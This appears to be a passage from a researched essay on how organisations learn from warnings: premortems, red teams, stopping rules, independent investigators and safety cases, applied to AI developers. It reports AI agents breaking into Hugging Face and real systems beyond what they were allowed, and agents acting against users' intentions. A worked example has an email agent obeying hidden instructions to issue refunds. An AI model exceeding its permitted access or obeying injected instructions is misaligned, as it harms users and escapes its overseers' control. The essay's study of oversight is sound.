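Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ran dangerous systems but seldom had accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and an electricity grid. These organisations had highly trained staff, put safety first, paid close attention to small problems and learned from them. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing. If these habits explained the good records, Perrow was too pessimistic.

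The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of the American nuclear arsenal. The military had strong reason to be careful with nuclear weapons, and there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. But Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots were preparing to take off in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer stopped them.

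Backups also caused trouble, as in 1968, when a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber in the area so its crew could confirm whether an enemy had attacked the base. If one of the bombs had exploded, it could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft, and looked exactly like an attack. Sagan also found that officers often hid or reinterpreted such incidents, so the military learned less from them than the Berkeley researchers would have expected.

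Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's evidence is consistent with either luck or strong defences. They criticise both schools for vague definitions. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash. He ranked mining and manufacturing lower, although mines and oil refineries have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they failed, which would make his theory circular.

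The absence of accidental nuclear explosions is weaker evidence against Perrow's argument than Leveson and colleagues suggest. By the standard applied earlier to the shuttle's flight record, 60 years without one rules out only a yearly risk above about 5 percent. The close calls Sagan documented are more informative. But Leveson and colleagues are right that complexity is often a choice. The designers of air traffic control divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Engineers can also remove a hazard instead of adding another backup, as Alice Hamilton proposed when she asked for a substitute for leaded petrol.

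Their criticism of the Berkeley research matters more for developers. The Berkeley researchers picked organisations with good records and then credited those records to the habits they saw. But these organisations had the unusual advantages of understanding their technology almost completely, changing it slowly and having safety as a main part of their job. In peacetime, for example, an aircraft carrier's commander can cancel flights in bad weather. A company that sells a new technology before anyone fully understands it, and alters it every few months, has none of these advantages.

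Even the rule that lets junior staff stop a landing may not work outside aircraft carriers. It works on a carrier because an aircraft that breaks off its landing is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, an aircraft that does so may cross the path of another taking off. Letting junior staff stop an activity is most useful where stopping creates no new danger.

Leveson and colleagues also accuse both schools of confusing safety with reliability, which means that parts do what their designers specified. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander was lost, probably because its software treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, and shut off the engines while it was still in the air. Every part had worked as specified. A review of how the legs and the software interacted could have found the fault, so an accident can be preventable even when no part breaks.

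### Knowing how it ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Some participants read only the description, and he told each of the others that one of the outcomes had occurred. He asked everyone to judge from the description how likely each outcome had been. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about one third, while those told that the British had won gave it more than half. Participants also considered different details relevant depending on which outcome they had been told.

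Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Witnesses at an inquiry may therefore sincerely exaggerate how worried they were before an accident.

In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest average effect. An investigator can avoid much of this bias by relying on documents written before the harm occurred, such as William Mansfield Clark's letter about leaded petrol and Bert Dunn's memo about relief valves. Knowledge of the outcome could not have influenced what Clark and Dunn wrote.

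Old documents do not protect against selection bias, however. A large organisation produces many worried memos, and researchers usually go looking for them only after something has gone wrong. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and that staff had given serious warnings in 18 of those 20. A researcher who studied only the disasters would find warnings in 90 percent of them and might conclude that a warning nearly always means trouble. But if staff had also given warnings in half of the 980 successful projects, the chance that a project with a warning would end in disaster was

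18 ÷ (18 + 490) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percent. For projects without a warning it was 2 ÷ 492, or 0.4 percent. The warnings were valuable, because they identified projects with nearly nine times the risk, but someone who ignored one would usually have got away with it. If staff had given warnings in 90 percent of the successful projects too, the warnings would have been worthless, and the disasters would have looked exactly the same.

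Turner, Perrow and Vaughan all started with disasters, so we cannot use their work to distinguish between these possibilities. The Berkeley researchers started with organisations that had good records, but did not check whether organisations with bad records had the same good habits.

### How often warnings prove wrong

The best-known attempt to count false alarms, by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, appeared in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. They examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms about health or the environment, and judged only four to be false alarms. One was the American swine flu programme of 1976, in which the government vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of a paralysing nerve disorder for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The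 others concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize.

Hansen and Tickner's figure of four out of 88, or less than 5 percent, does not measure how often warnings prove wrong. They counted only cases in which a government had acted and the danger had then turned out not to justify the action. They excluded alarms that regulators had ignored, some of which may well have been mistaken, and cases in which scientists were still undecided. They also started with famous disputes, so they would have missed warnings that everyone quickly forgot. Their count does show that critics often call something a false alarm when the evidence is unsettled or the danger is real.

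To estimate the true rate, researchers would have to collect warnings as people made them and follow each one for years. They would also need to separate the warnings that somebody acted on, such as those about CFCs. Nobody seems to have done this for new technologies.

Developers can be wrong to ignore warnings even when many of them are false alarms. About 70 percent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but most people would rather shelter unnecessarily a few times than be caught outside once. The same trade-off applied to OpenAI's alerts. Critics who warned about leaded petrol called for independent experiments, which would have cost little compared with the harm. Critics who called for abandoning a useful technology would need much better evidence.

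### What remains of the organisational account

The claim that organisations mishandled particular warnings best withstands the objection that critics are judging with hindsight. A developer cannot plead ignorance of something its own staff had written down before the harm occurred. This claim is strongest where critics can find the mistake without knowing the outcome, as they can with AECL's safety claims for the Therac-25.

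General claims about organisations are less well supported, because nobody knows how many organisations drift towards danger, suppress doubts or reward lucky managers without ever having a disaster. Nobody can therefore say what share of technological disasters better management would have prevented. It would clearly not have prevented the use of CFCs before 1974, and there may be many similar cases that researchers of organisations have had no reason to study.

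Ignorance and organisational failure can also occur together, and the objections separate them too sharply. Boeing did not know how cracks would spread in an old fuselage, and Babcock & Wilcox's customers did not understand what a stuck valve would do to their instruments. In both cases, an organisation failed to use what somebody did know. NASA could not predict how Challenger's seals would behave in extreme cold, but its managers could see that no shuttle had flown in such conditions.

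Developers can often recognise when they have gone beyond their evidence, and they can then protect people without knowing exactly what will go wrong. The US Navy moved the people of Rongelap Atoll before its nuclear tests in 1946. In 1954 the task force left them on the atoll for the Bravo test, which contaminated Rongelap and other atolls, and evacuated them two days after the explosion.

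## Methods for improving individual and group judgement

Psychologists and managers have devised several exercises to correct biased judgement and unchallenged agreement before they cause harm. Most tests of these exercises measure how confident people feel or how many ideas they list. Far fewer measure whether decisions or project outcomes improve.

### Premortems

A premortem is an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the reasons. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how to run one. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes separately writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete.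 The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The exercise mainly helps people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves, because finding fault becomes the task and no longer looks disloyal. In one session, a man who had said nothing during a long planning meeting pointed out that a program for military planners would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. Its developers already had a faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

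Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the study gave about 30 percent more reasons, and that the researchers did not assess how good those reasons were. Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may have added only three trivial ones.

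Premortems reduce confidence in a plan. Collins describes a 2010 experiment in which Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Confidence fell about twice as much after a premortem as after listing pros and cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar drop among 53 students assessing a cybersecurity plan, with an effect size of 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Nobody carried out either plan, so we cannot tell whether the less confident students were more accurate.

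The evidence on the quality of the ideas is better. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan, based on a real project, to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Teams used either a premortem or brainstorming, and had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes. Experts who did not know which method each team had used judged that premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible. Premortem teams also identified more of the serious risks that the real project had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018) reports that the premortem did better in three of the study's hypothesis tests. The experts scored teams of four to six people, so the study compared only about 20 teams.

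Evidence that premortems change behaviour is mixed. In a field experiment, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls than teams that used the standard military method, and took no longer. But *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people predicting sports results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams. Participants who did a premortem became less confident, but did no more than other participants to improve their results. They also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Developers could similarly list "users misused the product" and stop there, so the team leader should also ask what the team could have done differently.

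Some of the benefit may come just from discussing the task. In *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023), 119 three-person teams solved puzzles. Some teams first discussed five questions about what they wanted to achieve, what might help or hinder them, and how they would proceed. These teams seemed to perform better than teams that did not, although the questions emphasised success more than failure.

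### Considering the opposite

A person working alone can try to counter confirmation bias and motivated reasoning by asking what would be true if their judgement were wrong. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people assessing research on a controversial issue to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible. Developers who want to dismiss a failed safety test as badly designed could ask whether they would have noticed the flaw if the product had passed.

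The method also works on some experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to the first number one hears. Experts who listed arguments against that number were less influenced by it.

Asking people to list too many alternatives can increase bias instead of reducing it. In experiments described in *When debiasing backfires*, people who listed two ways an event could have turned out differently showed no significant hindsight bias. Those who had to list ten showed more bias, apparently because they found the task hard and concluded that there were few alternatives. *Integrating Temporal Biases* reports a similar result for students about to take a real exam. Listing 12 ways to fail affected their judgements in the same way as listing three ways to succeed.

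Premortems can backfire because they ask people for every reason they can think of why a plan might fail. Someone who struggles to think of many may decide that the plan is sound. Asking each of five people for three reasons would probably be safer than asking one person for 15.

*Activating a Mental Simulation Mind-Set through Generation of Alternatives* (2004) reports that the benefit of considering alternatives can spread to unrelated judgements when the alternatives come easily to mind. Evidence from professional work is more limited. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a technique that led medical students to consider more diagnoses, but says researchers still need to find out whether it makes diagnoses more accurate.

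### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is supposed to stop a group from agreeing too soon, and having one seems to help. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

A colleague who sincerely disagrees is more useful than one assigned to play devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion conflicted with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more arguments for what they already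 believed.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their view. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to make a hiring decision and gave each member different facts. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Those that began divided did better, even when every member had started with a wrong choice, because they had a reason to keep comparing facts.

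Training groups to discuss information better may not improve their decisions. Klocke (2007) tested two training exercises that led groups to discuss more information and to favour their first preference less, but did not lead to better decisions. In groups without the training, real disagreement did improve decisions.

De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefits of sincere dissent disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense. Managers also cannot produce such dissent on demand, but they can avoid driving doubters out and can invite people who already disagree to the meeting. If nobody disagrees, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview with Nemeth, suggests a substitute. The decision-maker spends several days writing about why the decision is wrong, then answers questions about it, because ten minutes of playing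 devil's advocate is not enough.

### Internal red teams

A red team attacks a plan or product as an opponent would. It can produce evidence as well as arguments, and a manager will find a successful break-in harder to dismiss than a colleague's worry. The independent testers of the space shuttle's flight software did this job well.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in American defence planning, report good results from combining the two methods. Between 2002 and 2007, Miller led an outside red team that reviewed military plans for the Pentagon. He says that in a couple of dozen reviews, the team and the officials who commissioned it always learned something new from a premortem. This is Miller's own account, with no comparison group, and what they learned may not have changed the plans.

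Another problem is that an internal red team depends on the people whose work it criticises. Barkett and colleagues warn that AI companies may record a red team's findings without giving the team authority to change the outcome. OpenAI's expert testers were in roughly this position before the GPT-4o update.

A company can check how thorough its red team is by planting faults. Suppose it secretly adds 20 faults to a product, and the red team finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the team finds three quarters of all faults, and the total number of real faults is about

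30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

so about ten remain. Real faults are probably harder to find, because nobody thought of them beforehand, so ten is likely to be an underestimate.

### Estimates from similar projects

People who plan a project from its details tend to leave out delays they have not imagined. Reference class forecasting avoids this by starting from what happened to similar projects. Roy-Stang and Davies describe three steps: identify similar past projects, collect results from at least five of them, and base the new estimate on the distribution of those results. If five earlier projects overran by 10, 20, 35, 60 and 150 percent, the median overrun is 35 percent, so a team that plans to finish in 12 months should expect to take about 16.

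The method is much less useful for rare disasters. If the new project is no different from n earlier ones, the chance that it will turn out worse than all of them is

1/(n + 1)

or one in six for five projects. A team would need 99 comparable projects before the worst of them marked a 1 in 100 risk, and developers of a new technology rarely have that many.

A team that estimates risk from the record of past projects has to decide which ones are comparable. NASA officials disputed Feynman's estimate for the shuttle's boosters on this point. The team can limit such arguments by choosing the comparison group before it looks at the results.

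### Training against bias

Telling people about a bias sometimes helps. Roy-Stang and Davies cite a study in which operations managers made fewer errors of one type after reading a definition and an example. But knowing about anchoring does not prevent it, and a warning about following the crowd had no effect in an experiment on financial decisions. Feedback and explanations made people less overconfident, but they remained far from accurate.

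Changing the conditions in which people work may do more than warning them. In a well-known problem, many people judge a woman more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Roy-Stang and Davies describe a replication in which 58 percent made this mistake. A small reward for the right answer reduced the figure to 33 percent, and letting people consult two others brought it down to 17 percent.

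In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues tested whether training to reduce bias carries over to a realistic decision. They studied 290 graduate students who worked on a business case modelled on the Challenger launch, without knowing it was testing them for bias. Students who had already taken a single training session were less likely to choose the riskier option suggested by the incomplete data. This is encouraging, but the students had no launch schedule to keep and no customer pressing them to change their minds.

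### Stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies in advance which findings will halt a project. It is meant to counter escalation of commitment and the temptation to explain away bad results. In Simonson and Staw's 1992 study of escalation, one technique that helped was setting a minimum target and agreeing to change course if the project missed it.

There is broader evidence that "if-then" plans help people do what they intend. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. Most of these plans concerned personal goals such as exercise, where keeping to the plan doesn't lose anyone else money.

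A stopping rule achieves little if the people it restrains can waive it. For example, the NASA manager who imposed a launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters kept waiving it.

### A release decision

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds. The five team members imagine that the company has had to withdraw the agent within a month, and each writes down why. Three write that it refunded the wrong orders, one that staff stopped checking its work, and one that attackers hid instructions in emails.

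Before the team discusses these stories, each member writes down the probability of a withdrawal. The estimates are 2, 3, 3, 5 and 25 percent. The company withdrew two of its last 12 similar products (17 percent) within a month. Most of the estimates are far below that rate, so the team asks about the outlier. The engineer who wrote 25 percent had seen an early version obey a hidden instruction. Nobody would have asked about the outlier if the team had reported only its median estimate of 3 percent.

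The team then agrees to delay the release if the agent pays out on even one of 300 test emails containing hidden instructions. An agent that fell for 1 percent of such emails would pass with a probability of only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

In the test, the agent pays out four times, a failure rate of 1.3 percent. Following the rule, the team delays the release, requires a person to approve every refund and tests the agent again on new emails. Without the rule, a manager under pressure could have called that failure rate acceptable.

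The rule has a cost, because even an agent that fell for only one such email in 1,000 would fail the test 26 percent of the time. It also needs to limit repeat tests. If the team could run the test up to five times and release the agent after any pass, the chance of releasing the 1 percent agent unchanged would rise from 5 percent to

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The exercises have changed the release date, the agent's powers and the way the team tests it. The company still plans to build such agents, and the exercises don't protect anyone from a failure that nobody imagined. Senior managers can still overrule the team, and a competitor can still release a similar agent without testing it.

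### Remedies for AI developers

Roy-Stang and Davies recommend several of these methods, and some others, to AI developers. Companies would record the reasons and forecasts behind each decision, so that hindsight could not distort them. Teams would document several possible risks before deciding which safety measures to work on, and people would form their own views before hearing which option was popular. Software would show decision-makers arguments against their position. People with no personal stake in a product would evaluate it before launch. Leading companies would commit in advance to specific responses if their models gained dangerous abilities.

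Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from laboratory studies in which people other than technology developers made other kinds of decisions. In 2025, Roy-Stang and Davies therefore called for field research in organisations that develop or regulate AI. They found no remedy for some biases, such as overestimating one's own self-control.

*Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that prompts people building AI applications to think about possible harms. Participants listed the harms that an email summariser might cause, used the tool on a different application, and then listed the harms that an article summariser might cause. They listed more harms after using the tool, but these were no more likely or severe on average. Many participants began to think about specific uses and the people affected, and some considered harms that could occur even when the product worked properly. As in the 1989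 study, the longer lists do not show that anyone would build a safer product.

Barkett and colleagues recommended in 2026 that AI companies hold premortems before launching models. They want teams to describe the chain of decisions that could lead to a disaster, as well as the technical fault, so that they have to state how much risk they are accepting. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would now block a launch if testers had a bad impression of the model, even when user trials looked good.

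To find out whether premortems reduce harm, a company could hold them before a randomly chosen half of its minor releases and count how many releases in each half had serious faults. It would need about 300 releases in each half to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share with serious faults from 30 to 20 percent. Major new models are released too rarely for this, but it may be feasible for a company that updates its products every day.

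### Exercises as a formality

The main objection to all these methods is that people under pressure can complete them without changing anything. Barkett and colleagues argue that organisations can follow every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because schedules and hierarchy influence the processes. Klein seems to share some of this concern. In 2019 he co-wrote "Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid", an unpublished paper on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street.

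Written records help to expose premortems done only for show, but they may also cause them, because people who expect a journalist or a lawyer to read their failure stories will write safer ones. Roy-Stang and Davies have good reasons for wanting written records. Miller and Rosenblum, however, held their government premortems in a trusted group and wrote nothing down, because they feared that leaks would undermine support for a plan and that some participants would use the exercise to weaken it. A reasonable compromise is to leave names off the stories, and to record the estimates, the stopping rule and any changes to the plan.

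The more successful exercises had some features in common. The torpedo teams had no career reason to defend the plan they worked on, and they could still suggest changes to it. The dissenters believed what they were arguing. The shuttle's software testers worked separately from the programmers, and staff investigated every error they found. Sincerity alone is not sufficient, since Thiokol's engineers sincerely objected the night before Challenger's launch and did not stop it. Barkett and colleagues propose requiring managers to answer safety objections in writing, and also sending those objections to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch.

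A company can look for signs of formality by counting how often an exercise changes a plan. If a properly run premortem changes one plan in five, the chance that 20 in a row would change nothing is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01

A manager who saw such a record should suspect that the teams were treating the process as a formality. A record full of changes would be less informative, because a team that knew its changes were being counted could make a trivial one each time.

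## Independent checks and the power to stop

A manager who wants to launch can overrule a team even after it has held a premortem, listed its doubts and agreed on a stopping rule. An independent check leaves part of the judgement to people who do not answer to that manager.

### What makes a check independent

Independence depends on who appoints and pays the checkers, what they can see, what they may publish and whether they can halt the work. A check can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, the people who certified parts of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf could see almost everything, but they were employed and paid by Boeing.

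The best evidence on how appointment and pay affect auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment that changed this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much the source of the money mattered. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model is to judge, so the same changes might not work as well for AI audits.

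### A safety authority inside the organisation

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board told NASA to create a technical authority with its own budget and no responsibility for schedules. This authority would decide what counted as an anomaly and whether to waive technical requirements. NASA adopted a version of this, and in June 2006 its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, formally recorded that the shuttle Discovery should not fly until engineers had redesigned some foam on its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but a single safe flight is very weak evidence that Griffin was right.

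This was still a large improvement on 1986, because the objection reached the top and the person who accepted the risk did so openly. But Scolese and O'Connor could not stop the launch.

The US Navy gives its technical authority more power. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard, and the Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. A project manager may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has accepted. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it had lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and which the programme had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Submarines also improved in other ways, so not all of the drop is due to SUBSAFE. The programme also covers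 a hazard that engineers understand well, which makes it easier to define an acceptable design.

Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to have safety teams that can halt a launch without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Such a team would face harder judgements than the Navy's engineers, and it would need agreement on what it was allowed to refuse.

### Reporting without blame

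On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

The FAA then offered not to punish pilots who reported their mistakes. Few did, because the FAA could also take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA staff remove the names, and the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. The system has since received more than two million reports.

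Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something goes wrong. The system's staff also can't ground an aircraft. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, a captain wrote to the system that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the MAX remained in service.

AI companies have no equivalent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR used information volunteered by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. A shared log could have been valuable in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw agents getting onto the internet. Several other companies later found that their own models had broken into real systems during tests.

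### Investigating accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, neither regulates aviation nor operates it, so it has no earlier decisions to defend. The president appoints its members and Congress funds it. It can demand documents and testimony, and it publishes its findings. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts for its investigations, but their lawyers and insurers may not take part, and nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

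The US National Transportation Safety Board decides how far a company may participate in its investigations. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters unreleased details about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX that January, so the safety board cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend changes. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing 230 people, and within months the board called for measures to keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks. The Federal Aviation Administration did not require such measures until 2008.

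### The outside investigation of OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, rather than the two days originally planned. They pointed out gaps in the roughly 285 transcripts they had received, and OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied a much fuller set. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

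METR and OpenAI agreed to limit METR's investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. The investigators were not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its systems had been compromised, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning. It had also blocked access to the model mainly responsible, so neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it.

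There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI called the AI tools that investigators used "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

An aviation investigator would have had the legal power to demand evidence and would have decided what to ask. The US National Transportation Safety Board can also ask managers why they kept operating after a warning. No outsider had that task at OpenAI, so the public still depends on the company's account of who knew about the message board in May and June, and why the tests continued.

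Unlike the NTSB, which does not need a manufacturer's invitation, the investigators also had to consider whether they would be invited back. METR admits that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it worried about discouraging them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It says this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions.

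Some of the criticism goes too far. The NTSB also relies on a manufacturer's engineers, and often takes more than a year to finish an investigation, whereas METR and Redwood Research published within a month of agreeing terms. Their report is best compared with the short preliminary account the NTSB issues after about 30 days. But no full outside investigation has followed. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation would need access to the models and training data as well as transcripts and staff, and could take months.

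OpenAI limited what the investigators could publish mainly to protect its intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers have secrets too.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain required one for every offshore oil installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases have the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the operator. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that flying was unsafe.

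The worst known failure of the method involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the design had contained this danger for decades. A safety case completed the year before the crash should have exposed it.

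BAE Systems had prepared most of the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and a third organisation, QinetiQ, was supposed to give independent advice. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes how all three assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They came to treat the work as completing documents. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and did not make this clear when it handed the work over. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have prevented the crash.

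The exercise was meant to find dangers that had not yet caused a crash, and the Ministry's thirty-year flying record was of little use for that. The record was still some evidence of safety, as NASA's 24 safe launches were. Leveson argued in 2011 that engineers should counter confirmation bias by trying to show that a system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents called "risk cases" for much the same reason.

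Anthropic's risk reports on its models resemble safety cases, and outsiders have begun to review them. The terms for outside reviewers have improved quickly. When METR (2025) reviewed some of OpenAI's safety experiments, it needed the company's approval to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Under an arrangement announced in October 2026, six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*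 (Сизов, 2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the new access, supported the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early threshold is meant to draw attention while the risk is still low, so a company that explains away crossing one has less warning before it reaches the next.

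METR was also free to disclose that Anthropic had heavily redacted the companion assessment. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

### Protecting people who speak up

Whistleblowers can reveal things no auditor thought to ask about. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than the companies' auditors did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

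Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, and reporting fraud is different from warning of danger. Someone who reveals a false invoice can point to a crime, but Boisjoly's warnings about the O-rings did not describe one. A law that protects only reports of lawbreaking would do little to protect engineers like him.

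Even good whistleblower protection comes too late for a decision that managers will make within hours. It is more useful for dangers that build up over months, as the O-ring damage did, if someone outside the company can act on the report.

### How American nuclear plants police each other

After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities realised that one badly run reactor could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO is called *Hostages of Each Other*.

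INPO sends a team, including staff from other utilities, to each plant for about two weeks every two years or so. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with good practice elsewhere and gives the plant a grade. The report stays confidential, but the heads of the utilities learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account, so a poor grade costs money.

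Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over the same period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules and operators gained experience, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. INPO's criticism was not always enough on its own. It had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner made serious changes only after the NRC discovered operators asleep on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

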